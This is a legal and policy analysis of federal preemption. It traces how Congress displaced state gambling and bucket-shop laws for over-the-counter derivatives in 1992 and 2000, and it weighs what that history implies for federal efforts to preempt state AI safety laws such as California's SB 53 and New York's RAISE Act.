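# Federal Preemption of State Derivatives Law as a Precedent for Preempting State AI Safety Laws

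## Preemption, over-the-counter derivatives and state AI safety laws

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the United States Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Congress has preempted state law in most large industries, including banking, air travel, medicines and car safety, usually by replacing state requirements with federal ones.

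In 1992 and 2000, Congress stopped states from applying their gambling and bucket-shop laws to privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other price, rate or event. Bucket-shop laws forbid taking bets on prices under the guise of buying and selling securities or commodities. In 2000, Congress also barred most federal regulation of these contracts. After the 2008 financial crisis, it created a federal regime for them in 2010. In 2025, members of Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence, without offering federal rules to replace them. This section examines what the derivatives episode implies for that proposal, especially for state laws on the safety of the most capable AI models.

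### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, forbids states to enforce any law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court held that this clause barred a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise their fares. Although the guidelines regulated advertising, the Court found them related to prices because they referred to fares and would probably have affected them.

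Courts can also infer preemption when a statute does not mention it. They find field preemption when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that there is no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Nuclear safety is one such field, so a state may not regulate a reactor to protect people from radiation. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court let California restrict new plants because the state's reasons were economic.

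Conflict preemption is narrower, and applies when state law gets in the way of a particular federal rule or purpose. In the Supreme Court's example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%. No seller can obey both, so the state law is preempted.

Derivatives and AI mostly raise questions of express preemption, where the answer depends heavily on the statute's wording. The federal railroad safety statute lets states regulate until a federal rule exists "covering the subject matter". In a case about a collision at a level crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits displaced a state-law claim that the train had gone too fast. A claim about inadequate warning devices survived because the federal rules did not sufficiently cover that subject. A clause of this kind displaces state law only where federal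 rules already cover the subject, a condition that the airline clause lacks.

### Floors, ceilings and gaps

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. For example, federal wage law sets what the Department of Labor (2016) describes as a national floor, and employers must pay more than the federal minimum where state law requires it.

A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does. In 2000 the Supreme Court considered a state-law claim that a carmaker was negligent in selling a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, partly to hold down costs and partly to let the public get used to airbags. A state-law duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away, so the claim failed, but the carmaker still had to meet federal safety standards.

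Both arrangements presuppose a federal rule. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviewed a century of federal responses to new technologies and found that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without a federal replacement, meaning binding federal rules for the same conduct. When many states began to consider their own nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food manufacturers asked Congress for one national standard. Congress wrote strict federal rules, which states could enforce but not change. But after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state requirements and substituted a much weaker federal one.

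Deregulatory preemption removes state rules on conduct that federal law also declines to regulate. The legal scholar Jonathan Remy Nash named it "null preemption". *Null Preemption* (Nash 2010) defines it as the federal government setting a "zero level" of regulation and stopping the states from filling the space. One of his examples again involves the airline statute. After passengers had sat for hours in grounded aircraft, often without food or water, New York passed a passenger "bill of rights". A federal appeals court struck it down in 2008 under the 1978 preemption clause. The Department of Transportation was considering similar measures at the time but did not issue them until the end of 2009, so neither level of government had a rule in force in the meantime.

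Null preemption differs from an ordinary absence of regulation. If nobody has regulated an activity and nothing preempts the states, any state legislature that sees a problem can act. Under null preemption, the problem can be addressed only if the federal government regulates the activity itself or lifts the bar on state action.

People can disagree about whether a law creates a gap. Before 1996 many states set minimum substantive standards for securities sold to the public, whereas federal law relied on disclosure by issuers. Congress then barred the state standards for nationally traded securities. Nash points out that if disclosure and substantive standards are two means to the same end, investors kept their protection and Congress only chose between tools. But if substantive standards do something that disclosure cannot, removing them left a gap. The same difficulty arises with any federal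 AI law that covers the same subject as a state law but imposes a different kind of duty.

Nash distinguishes the decision to leave an activity unregulated from the decision to impose that choice on every state. He does not hold that regulation is always better than none. But a federal official who is sure an activity should go unregulated might still have poor grounds for making that choice nationally, since states may weigh costs differently or prefer more caution. Nash allows an exception where state rules would impose substantial costs on other states and federal regulation would cost more than it is worth. That exception is significant for AI because a model developer sells the same product nationwide, and supporters of preemption say that one state's rules can bind everybody.

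The Constitution also limits preemption, though how far is not entirely clear. Fu and Phillips-Robins read a 2018 Supreme Court decision to mean that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. According to Adkins and colleagues, the decision requires preemption to rest on a federal law that confers rights or imposes restrictions on private actors, and the airline clause passes that test because it gives airlines a federal right to do certain things subject only to federal constraints. A statute that mostly frees companies from state rules might therefore satisfy the Court, provided that Congress drafts it as a right of the companies and not as an order to the states.

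A moratorium bars states from enforcing their laws on a subject, usually for a fixed period. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) distinguishes it from preemption proper because it pauses state authority without permanently nullifying the laws or requiring a federal standard. The paper was written for the Center for American Progress, which opposes such measures for AI. Supporters of moratoriums often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. That act covered one well-defined activity and had an expiry date. The AI moratorium that the Senate struck from a budget bill in 2025, by 99 votes to 1, would have covered most state AI regulation for five or ten years. While it lasts, a moratorium without federal rules has the same effect as deregulatory preemption. The difference is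 that it ends, and how reassuring that is depends on how fast the subject changes in the meantime.

### Futures, swaps and credit default swaps

The simplest derivative is a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* (2012) gives the example of a contract for 1,000 barrels of oil at $55 a barrel. If the price rises to $60 the next day, the buyer gains $5,000 and the seller loses $5,000, because the buyer can pay $55 for oil worth $60. Neither has to own any oil, since traders settle most of these contracts in cash.

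Futures trade on an exchange, whose clearing house becomes the opposite party to each trader and guarantees payment. To protect itself, the clearing house takes a deposit, called margin, from each trader ($7,763 for this contract in 2009) and adds gains or subtracts losses every day. A seller who has lost $10,000 in two days has lost more than her deposit and has already had to pay in more. Losses become visible quickly, and a trader who cannot pay does not directly cause the trader on the other side to fail.

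In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments. Suppose a company has a $10 million loan at a floating rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 5% a year on $10 million and to receive the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate is 6% for a year, the bank owes the company $600,000 and the company owes the bank $500,000, so the bank pays the difference of $100,000, which covers the company's loan interest above 5%. If the floating rate is 4%, the company pays the bank $100,000. The $10 million, which traders call the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands under the swap.

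In a credit default swap, or CDS, the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a named borrower or security defaults or, in some contracts, suffers a lesser "credit event" such as a cut in its credit rating. *Credit Default Swaps* (Murphy, 2008) describes an institution that owns a $1 million bond and pays $1,000 a year for protection. After two years, a rating agency downgrades the bond, and its market value falls by $12,000. The seller pays the institution $12,000, so the institution has lost only the $2,000 it paid in fees.

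A CDS resembles insurance, but the buyer need not own the debt that the contract refers to or suffer any loss. The CDS is called covered if the buyer owns that debt and naked if not. A naked CDS can be a gamble, but it can also be a hedge, which offsets a risk the buyer already bears. For example, a company that supplies parts to General Motors may own none of its bonds and still stand to lose badly if the carmaker fails.

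State gambling and bucket-shop laws mattered to this market because its contracts resemble bets. The usual defence of derivatives is that they let businesses shed unwanted risks, and that trading on a public exchange produces prices everyone else can use to plan. Speculators help with this, because a firm that wants to shed a risk must find somebody willing to take it. The argument about public prices is much weaker for contracts that nobody outside the deal can see.

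The parties to an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative agree its terms privately, normally with a large bank acting as dealer. Before 2010, some 20 or 30 institutions accounted for virtually the whole market. The contracts did not trade on an exchange, so there was no public venue with rules on fair trading. Federal law did not require them to go through a clearing house, so each party depended on the other's ability to pay, possibly years later or during a panic. Dealers and customers did not have to report their trades either. The Congressional Research Service notes that very little information on prices, volumes or individual positions reached the public or the regulators, even though OTC products were economically interchangeable with those traded on regulated exchanges.

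"Unregulated" here describes the contracts and the market in them, but many of the firms that traded them did have a regulator. Murphy explains that federal supervisors examined how the big banks managed their derivatives risk, though no federal financial regulator directly oversaw the market.

The notional amount of all OTC derivatives rose from $95 trillion in 2000 to $592 trillion in 2008, but notional amounts greatly overstate what is at stake. Credit default swaps had a notional amount of $57.9 trillion in December 2007. Their gross market value was $2.0 trillion, about 3.5% as much but still a very large sum to leave without a public record.

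### State AI safety laws and the police power

A state AI safety law places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build products. It addresses extreme risks, such as a model helping an amateur make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a large cyberattack. Typically the developer must publish a plan for managing such risks, report serious safety incidents to the authorities and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. Fu and Phillips-Robins surveyed bills of this type in three states in September 2025 and found mostly transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. New York's bill went further and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of deadly or very costly incidents. Most state AI laws deal instead with particular uses of AI, such as sexual imagery of real people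 or deceptive political advertising, and a broad moratorium would cover those laws as well.

States can pass such laws under their police power, which is their general power to govern, including to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no equivalent and must rely on the powers listed in the Constitution, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. A state therefore does not need permission from Congress to regulate a new hazard, whether a fraudulent broker or an AI model, and its law stands unless it violates the Constitution or federal law preempts it.

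The Supreme Court has at times protected this power by presuming that federal law does not displace it unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress". States cannot rely heavily on this presumption, because Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied it inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that decision. If Congress enacts an express preemption clause on AI, whether state AI safety laws survive will probably depend on the clause's exact wording.

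## What the 1992 and 2000 federal laws displaced

The state laws that Congress preempted for derivatives were mostly old rules against gambling on prices. They made certain contracts void, criminal, or both, but they did not create a supervisor for swaps or require dealers to hold capital or report their trades. Swap dealers therefore faced a greater threat from customers who lost money and went to court to avoid paying than from state inspectors.

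### State law on wagers and bucket shops

The oldest rule the federal laws displaced came from judges. At common law, a contract to sell wheat next March is valid even if the seller has no wheat yet, as long as both sides intend delivery. If they intend only that the loser will pay the difference between the agreed price and the market price in March, they have made a difference contract. The Supreme Court held in *Irwin v. Williar* (1884) that such a contract is a wager and void. The winner could not sue for the money, but the rule carried no fine or prison term.

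The rule depended on what the parties had intended, which was hard to prove and easy for the losing party to dispute afterwards. The courts narrowed the rule over time. In 1905 the Supreme Court held that traders on the Chicago Board of Trade who set off purchases against sales had done the equivalent of delivering, which protected ordinary exchange futures. Courts also tended to enforce a difference contract when one party was using it to hedge a risk it already had. The law professor Lynn Stout later blamed the loss of the rule for much of the speculation that preceded the 2008 crisis.

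Many states added gaming statutes. New York's covers bets on "any unknown or contingent event", a phrase wide enough to include a company's default. It voids the contract and lets a loser who has paid sue to recover the money. These statutes might not have applied to swaps between businesses. In *Credit Derivatives*, a legal practice guide from about 1999, Sackheim noted an argument that New York's gaming and bucket-shop statutes were never meant to cover commercial parties doing lawful business. The only case he could cite for it was a 1968 decision by a New York City court.

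States also had harsher laws against bucket shops, which took customers' orders for shares or grain but never executed them on an exchange. Dinallo (2008), then New York's insurance superintendent, described their history to the Senate in *The Role of Financial Derivatives in the Current Financial Crisis*. A bucket shop took the other side of each customer's bet, and when a strong market movement wiped it out, the owners left town and the customers held worthless tickets. New York outlawed bucket shops in 1909, after the banking panic of 1907, and other states passed similar laws. According to Dinallo, nearly all the shops closed before New York's law took effect, so there was little left to enforce it against.

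The New York law, section 351 of the state's General Business Law, applies to contracts to buy or sell securities or commodities on credit or margin when the parties do not intend a genuine purchase or sale (New York State Senate, *Acts prohibited; penalty for violation*, 2014). Making such a contract is a felony if the parties mean to settle it by public market quotations, to close it when those quotations reach a certain figure, or to pay only the difference between them. Running a bucket shop is also a felony. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) defines a bucket shop as any place where somebody makes or offers one of these contracts, so the term could in principle cover a bank's trading floor.

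Dinallo told the senators that this prohibition sounded "exactly like a naked credit default swap." But he didn't mention that section 351 forbids only contracts settled or closed by reference to public quotations or prices on an exchange or market where the security trades. A credit default swap pays out on a default or similar event, and the amount usually depends on what the bond is then worth, which the parties could find out by asking dealers for bids. A prosecutor would have had to argue that those bids were public market quotations, and that buying protection on a bond was a purchase or sale of the bond on margin. Both arguments are possible, but neither is obviously right.

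### Exchange trading under federal law, private trading under both

These state laws did not apply to exchange-traded futures because federal law had displaced them. The central rule of the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 (CEA), the federal futures statute, is that futures must trade on a regulated exchange (Greenberger 2011, *Overwhelming a Financial Regulatory Black Hole with Legislative Sunlight*). Knowingly breaking that rule is a felony. In return, traders got public prices, a clearing house and federal policing of fraud and manipulation.

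The *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974* created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to administer the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures. A proviso preserved the powers of state authorities "except as hereinabove provided", which left room for dispute about which powers the states had kept. In 1975, for example, Indiana redefined "security" to include futures contracts, which meant brokers had to register with the state. A 1978 law review note, *The Pre-emption Doctrine and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act*, examined whether federal law still allowed this and favoured the state.

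Congress settled much of this in the *Futures Trading Act of 1982* (1983), signed in January 1983. It provided that the CEA does not preempt state statutes applied to off-exchange transactions or to people who failed to register with the CFTC as required. The House committee still wanted a single federal programme for exchange-traded futures. Its reason, quoted in a February 2026 court brief reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), was that the "somewhat esoteric nature of the commodity futures markets" called for knowledgeable and uniform enforcement.

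After 1982, only federal futures law applied to trading on an exchange, while off-exchange trading could fall under federal law, state law or both. As is conventional, state law gave way only where a federal replacement existed. The arrangement did not account for swaps. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, dated the first over-the-counter derivative to 1981 in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). Dealers arranged swaps privately, off the exchanges, where state law still applied.

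### The risk that a swap was void

The dealers' difficulty began with the CEA, which does not define a futures contract, so courts and the CFTC looked for typical features. Sackheim lists standardised terms, sales to the general public, margin payments, the ability to cancel a position with an opposite trade, and the purpose of shifting price risk without transferring the commodity. An interest-rate swap clearly has the last feature and may have some of the others.

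If a swap was a futures contract, it was illegal because it did not trade on an exchange. If it was not a futures contract, the Commodity Exchange Act did not protect it from state law, and a court might find it a wager. A swap could also be both an illegal futures contract and a wager, because the 1982 Act let states apply their statutes to off-exchange futures as well.

The danger was greatest for a dealer with a balanced book. Suppose a dealer agrees to a swap with a manufacturer and cancels the risk through an opposite swap with a bank. Rates then move so that the manufacturer owes the dealer $100,000 and the dealer owes the bank $100,000. If a court excuses the manufacturer from paying, the dealer must still pay the bank, and it loses $100,000 instead of breaking even.

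In 1989 the CFTC tried to reassure the market with a policy statement saying it would not treat a swap as a future if the parties tailored the terms individually, settled in cash, entered into the swap in connection with their business and did not market it to the public. The swap also could not use a clearing house or a margin system, or be cancelled by an exchange-style offsetting trade. Sackheim explains that this was not enough because the statement restrained only the CFTC. A counterparty could still ask a court to find the swap illegal, and state gambling law was unaffected. Greenberger adds that dealers considered the statement's legal force uncertain because the CEA did not yet explicitly allow the CFTC to exempt anything from the exchange-trading rule.

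A federal court ruling in a New York oil case increased the alarm in April 1990. Transnor, a Bermuda company, had agreed in December 1985 to buy two cargoes of North Sea crude at an average of $24.50 a barrel for delivery the following March. By the end of March the price had fallen to $13.80, and Transnor refused to take the oil. It sued several oil companies, alleging they had conspired to push the price down. One of their defenses was that the contracts were "forward" contracts, which the CEA excludes because they are ordinary sales with delivery postponed.

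The judge disagreed. In *Transnor (Bermuda) v. BP North America Petroleum*, Conner (1990) found that traders made 95% of the deals in this market to speculate or hedge, without calling for delivery. The contracts required delivery and gave neither party a right to cancel, but their terms were so standardised that traders routinely cancelled them against one another. Conner held that the "opportunity" to offset, together with a tacit expectation that traders would use it, was enough to make the contracts futures. On that reasoning, the large companies in this market had been trading illegal contracts for years.

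Conner's ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. He denied the oil companies' motion to end the case before trial, but he did not declare any contract void. The contracts were for physical oil, so the decision did not bind anyone on swaps. Some nine years later, Sackheim could still write that no court or CFTC decision had found a privately negotiated swap to be a futures or option contract. The reasoning still worried swap dealers because they too dealt in increasingly standard contracts that shifted price risk without delivery.

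There is also little sign of lasting damage to the oil market itself. In September 1990, the CFTC issued an interpretation that treated the oil contracts as forwards. One commissioner objected in *Dissent of Commissioner West* (West, 1990). He acknowledged that trading had reportedly dropped just after the ruling and that some traders feared private lawsuits. But a trade journal had reported more trading in April 1990 than in April 1989, and volume had risen in both July and August. West also agreed with Conner about the contracts. Investment banks and trading companies had made about 57% of the sales between 1983 and 1988, and to him that did not look like a market for moving oil.

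### The 1992 Act and the CFTC's swap exemption

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-546* (1992), the Futures Trading Practices Act, gave the CFTC new power to exempt a contract from the exchange-trading rule, or from nearly any other part of the CEA, if it judged the exemption to be in the public interest. To lift the exchange-trading rule, the CFTC also had to find that only "appropriate persons" would enter into the contract and that the exemption would not seriously hinder regulation by the CFTC or the exchanges. The long list of appropriate persons included banks, insurers, governments, and any business with a net worth above $1 million or total assets above $5 million.

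Congress wrote a special provision letting the CFTC exempt swaps "promptly", with effect from October 23, 1974, the date of the Act that created the agency. The exemption could therefore protect old contracts as well as new ones. It could not cover swaps that belonged to a class of interchangeable contracts with standardised economic terms, because those too closely resembled exchange-traded futures.

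The 1992 law preempted some state laws through a short amendment to a 1982 clause that had preserved state statutes for off-exchange transactions. Under the amendment, state gaming and bucket-shop laws, other than general antifraud provisions, no longer applied to transactions that the CFTC had exempted. Preemption therefore depended on a federal agency's decision. If the CFTC did not exempt a class of contracts, or if a particular swap did not meet the exemption's conditions, state gambling law applied as before.

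The House and Senate negotiators who settled the final bill said in their conference report that their aim was "legal certainty under both the Act and state gaming and bucket shop laws", as quoted in the brief in *2026 Membership Book FINAL*. They believed that some off-exchange products were different enough from futures to make the usual regulation unnecessary, and they did not propose other regulation in its place.

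The CFTC issued its swap exemption in January 1993. A swap qualified if it met four conditions:

- Both parties were eligible participants, meaning financial firms and other institutions of some size, or wealthy individuals.
- The swap did not belong to a class of interchangeable contracts with standardised economic terms.
- Each party's creditworthiness was a material consideration in the deal.
- The parties did not trade it on a system where many participants could accept each other's offers.

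More than 30 organisations and individuals commented on the proposal, and all supported it except four futures exchanges and a commodity trade association. The exchanges had an obvious commercial interest, since they would remain regulated while their competitors did not, but the CFTC changed the rule in response to their objections. It kept its power to pursue fraud in exempt swaps. It also stated that the CEA's ban on manipulating commodity prices still applied to people who traded those swaps, and that the exemption affected no state law except gaming and bucket-shop law.

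A swap that met the conditions was now free of both state gambling law and almost all federal futures law. The CFTC exempted swaps only "to the extent" that they might be futures, without deciding whether they were.

One of the two remaining doubts was whether swaps had become too standardised to qualify for the exemption. Greenberger points out that in 1992 the dealers' trade association published an 18-page model contract with standard clauses on default, early termination, governing law and many other matters. But the exemption's condition concerned economic terms, and parties still negotiated the rate, amount and length of each swap. The model contract alone would hardly have disqualified a swap, although the objection became harder to answer as trading grew more uniform.

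The other doubt was more serious and mattered most for credit default swaps. Section 2(a)(1)(B) of the CEA, which divided authority between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), banned futures on individual corporate securities, and Congress had not let the CFTC grant exemptions from it. If a swap on a corporate bond was a futures contract, the CFTC could not make it legal. The CFTC told the market that it could keep relying on the 1989 policy statement for such swaps, and the conferees had written that they did not mean to question existing ones. But only a formal exemption preempted state gambling law, and the policy statement was not one.

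Sackheim set out the arguments a lawyer could make in 1999. One was that a credit default swap depends on an event, such as a bankruptcy or restructuring, and not on the price of a bond, so it was not a contract on a security and the 1993 exemption could cover it. This argument was stronger when the underlying debt was a bank loan, which may not be a security. Alternatively, the lawyer could call the swap an option on a security, because the buyer pays a fee for a right to be paid, or a forward contract, if the buyer would hand over the actual bond. Either classification took the swap outside the CEA but lacked the preemption that came with the exemption, so a party who relied on it could still face a claim that the swap was an illegal bet. Sackheim therefore advised lawyers to seek the 1993 exemption where they could.

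### The dispute of 1998 and 1999

In May 1998 the CFTC, then chaired by Brooksley Born, published a "concept release", a document that asks for comments before any rules are proposed. The CFTC noted that the over-the-counter market had grown dramatically since 1993 and asked whether its exemptions needed to change. According to figures Gensler cites, outstanding swaps had reached a notional value of about $80 trillion by 1998, compared with $13.5 trillion for exchange-traded futures and options.

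The question itself threatened dealers. In June 1998 Born told a House subcommittee that swaps violated the CEA if they were in fact futures or options and no exemption covered them. This was a fair statement of the law, but it also reminded dealers that a losing party might still escape its debts and that the CFTC could narrow the exemption on which the preemption depended. The Treasury Secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly objected to the release. In October 1998 Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999.

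The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the same four agencies, reported in November 1999, after Born had left. The group recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the CEA. Gensler recalls its reasoning that such traders did not need the protections the general public needs. That reasoning addresses the risk that one party will cheat another, but it has little bearing on losses that spread to people who never traded a swap.

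### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000

President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA) on December 21, 2000. According to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report, the bill's purposes included promoting innovation and reducing "systemic risk by enhancing legal certainty". Systemic risk is the danger that one failure will bring down many firms. The concern was that a court ruling against swaps could cause a crisis by making a huge number of contracts uncollectable at once. The bill also aimed to let clearing houses handle over-the-counter contracts, but it did not require anyone to use a clearing house.

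**Exclusion from futures law.** Under the CEA as amended, most contracts on interest rates, currencies, securities and credit risk were outside the statute if both parties were "eligible contract participants" and did not trade on an organised facility. Eligible participants were mainly financial firms, governments, larger businesses and wealthy individuals. Because the exclusion expressly covered credit risk, it largely resolved the problem Sackheim had described a year earlier. For swaps offered by banks, the U.S. Code's *Exclusion of covered swap agreements* further provided that the CFTC "shall not exercise regulatory authority" over them, except in connection with clearing. The exclusion was also firmer than the 1993 exemption because the CFTC could not add new conditions to it or revoke it.

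**Limits on the SEC.** The CFMA amended the securities statutes to exclude these swaps from the definition of "security." Dinallo describes the result as a ban on SEC regulation with an exception for enforcement against fraud. The SEC could sue over fraud, manipulation or insider trading in a swap based on a security, but it could not require parties to report such swaps or keep records of them, or make other rules to prevent fraud in advance. It would therefore often have had to discover wrongdoing without the data regulators normally use.

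A party could no longer escape a swap by finding a technical fault in its legal status. For swaps offered by banks, 7 U.S.C. § 27f provided that no contract was void under federal or state law "based solely on" a failure to meet the conditions of an exemption or exclusion. A parallel clause in the Commodity Exchange Act covered other eligible participants. These clauses addressed the fear that *Transnor* had raised. The CFTC had already proposed a similar rule, under which a breach of the 1993 conditions alone would not let a party cancel an exempt swap. The word "solely" in the statute left other defences open, such as fraud or an official's lack of authority to sign.

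The main preemption clause, section 16(e)(2) of title 7 in the U.S. Code's *Commission operations* (2004), provides that the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) overrides state and local laws that ban or regulate gambling or bucket shops. It excepts antifraud provisions "of general applicability," repeating the wording of 1992. The override applied to contracts that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 excluded or exempted from the CEA, contracts that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission exempted under its 1992 power, and certain electronic trading facilities. Section 27f contained a similar clause for bank swaps. Congress repealed the bank-swap exclusion and cut back section 27f in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act brought swaps under federal regulation.

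States usually lose authority over a subject because a federal rule covers it, as under the railroad safety statute. Under section 16(e)(2), they lost authority over a swap because Congress had removed it from the federal statute. For state gaming and bucket-shop laws, this is a very clear case of deregulatory preemption. In 1992 Congress had made the loss of state law depend on an agency's finding that an exemption served the public interest. In 2000 Congress made that judgment itself for entire classes of contracts, including many that did not yet exist.

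The clause very probably displaced the common-law rule on difference contracts as well. It covers "any State or local law", which is naturally read to include judge-made rules, and the difference-contract rule concerns gaming because it voids wagers.

Much of state law survived, however. The clause names gaming and bucket-shop laws but not insurance law, so it did not stop a state from treating some credit default swaps as insurance and requiring their sellers to hold reserves, although New York's Insurance Department issued an opinion in 2000 that discouraged this. General state antifraud laws and ordinary contract law still applied. States could also generally still prosecute bucket shops that took small bets from the public, because their customers would rarely be eligible contract participants.

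### One bond and two contracts

The effect of these changes depends on who is buying protection. Suppose a bank owns a company's $10 million bond and buys a credit default swap on it for $100,000 a year. A hedge fund with no stake in the company buys an identical swap. After two years the company defaults, the bond falls to $4 million, and the seller owes each buyer $6 million. The payment covers the bank's loss on the bond, leaving it down only the $200,000 it paid in fees. The fund had no loss to cover, so it makes $5.8 million after the same fees.

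The table shows how each body of law would have treated the two swaps, using New York law to represent state law. It assumes all the parties are large institutions that negotiated privately. Credit default swaps hardly existed before 1992, so for the first period the table applies the law of the time to a later product.

| Body of law | Swap | Before 1992 | After the 1993 exemption | After 2000 |
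|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal futures law | Both | Possibly an illegal off-exchange future | Exempt if the swap is not a future on a security, which was open to argument | Excluded |
| Federal securities law | Both | Possibly an option on a security | As before | Not a security, but SEC can pursue fraud |
| Gaming statute and difference-contract rule | Covered (bank) | Probably enforceable as a hedge | Preempted if the swap is exempt, otherwise as before | Preempted |
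| Gaming statute and difference-contract rule | Naked (fund) | At risk of being a void wager | Preempted if the swap is exempt, otherwise as before | Preempted |
| Bucket-shop law | Covered (bank) | Unlikely to apply if the bank will hand over the bond | Preempted if the swap is exempt, otherwise as before | Preempted |
| Bucket-shop law | Naked (fund) | Arguably a felony if settled in cash | Preempted if the swap is exempt, otherwise as before | Preempted |
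| Insurance law | Covered (bank) | Possibly insurance | As before | As before, and not preempted |
| Insurance law | Naked (fund) | Probably not insurance | As before | As before, and not preempted |
| General antifraud law | Both | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Before 1992, the seller's best chance of avoiding payment was against the fund, because the seller could argue that the fund had no risk to hedge and had bet $200,000 on a bankruptcy. If the company had stayed healthy, the fund might have used the same argument to sue under the gaming statute and get its fees back. The bank had a much stronger position because courts were used to enforcing hedges, although it still had to worry about federal futures law.

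The 1993 exemption improved the fund's position but did not make it safe. To rely on the preemption, the fund had to show that the swap qualified, and the seller could respond that a contract on a corporate bond was a contract on a security, which the CFTC had no power to exempt. With $6 million at stake, a seller might well have made that argument. After 2000, the seller could no longer make it, and the fund could enforce its swap on the same terms as the bank.

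## What federal proposals would do to state AI laws

State legislators wrote the AI laws at issue recently and with AI developers in mind, whereas the state gambling statutes that Congress preempted in 2000 were decades older than the swaps they threatened. Federal proposals to preempt the AI laws range from a ten-year bar on enforcing nearly all state AI law to a bill that would replace a few state duties with stricter federal ones.

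### The state laws at stake

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

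Under SB 53, every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the law also protects employees who raise concerns, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The developer writes its own safety framework rather than meeting a standard set by SB 53, and the state can penalise it for ignoring that framework or misdescribing the risks.

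New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it that December. The final law follows California's approach and uses the same revenue threshold. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

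Colorado's AI Act addresses unfair decisions about individuals rather than catastrophes. The 2024 version would have made companies assess and manage the risk that "high-risk" AI systems would discriminate. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race, sex and religion, in breach of the Equal Protection Clause.

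Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must tell people when they use an automated system to make an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan, and must explain an adverse decision within 30 days. People can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give their business customers documentation on a system's limitations and known risks. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and through 2029 companies get a chance to fix violations before paying a penalty.

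Addicting Info reported in late October that litigation over the remaining provisions was continuing. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed to the rewrite, because industry had criticised the original act from the start and Colorado had already delayed it.

### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Riggs, *Moratoria After Murphy*). The House text exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology and laws carrying criminal penalties. It included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

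The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law within six months of the Senate's 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium. Both rely on civil penalties, so the exception for criminal laws would not have covered them, and the House version would have blocked their enforcement until 2035.

The moratorium's clause was much broader than the CFMA's, which applied only to gaming and bucket-shop laws. Because the moratorium covered a technology, its reach would have grown as businesses put AI into more products, including products no member of Congress had in mind in 2025.

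### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump next tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to sue over state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

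Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations authorised by Congress can void a state statute, so the executive order removed no state law. It also created no duties for developers. Its only leverage over states was the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. A state willing to lose the broadband grant can keep its AI law unless a court strikes it down.

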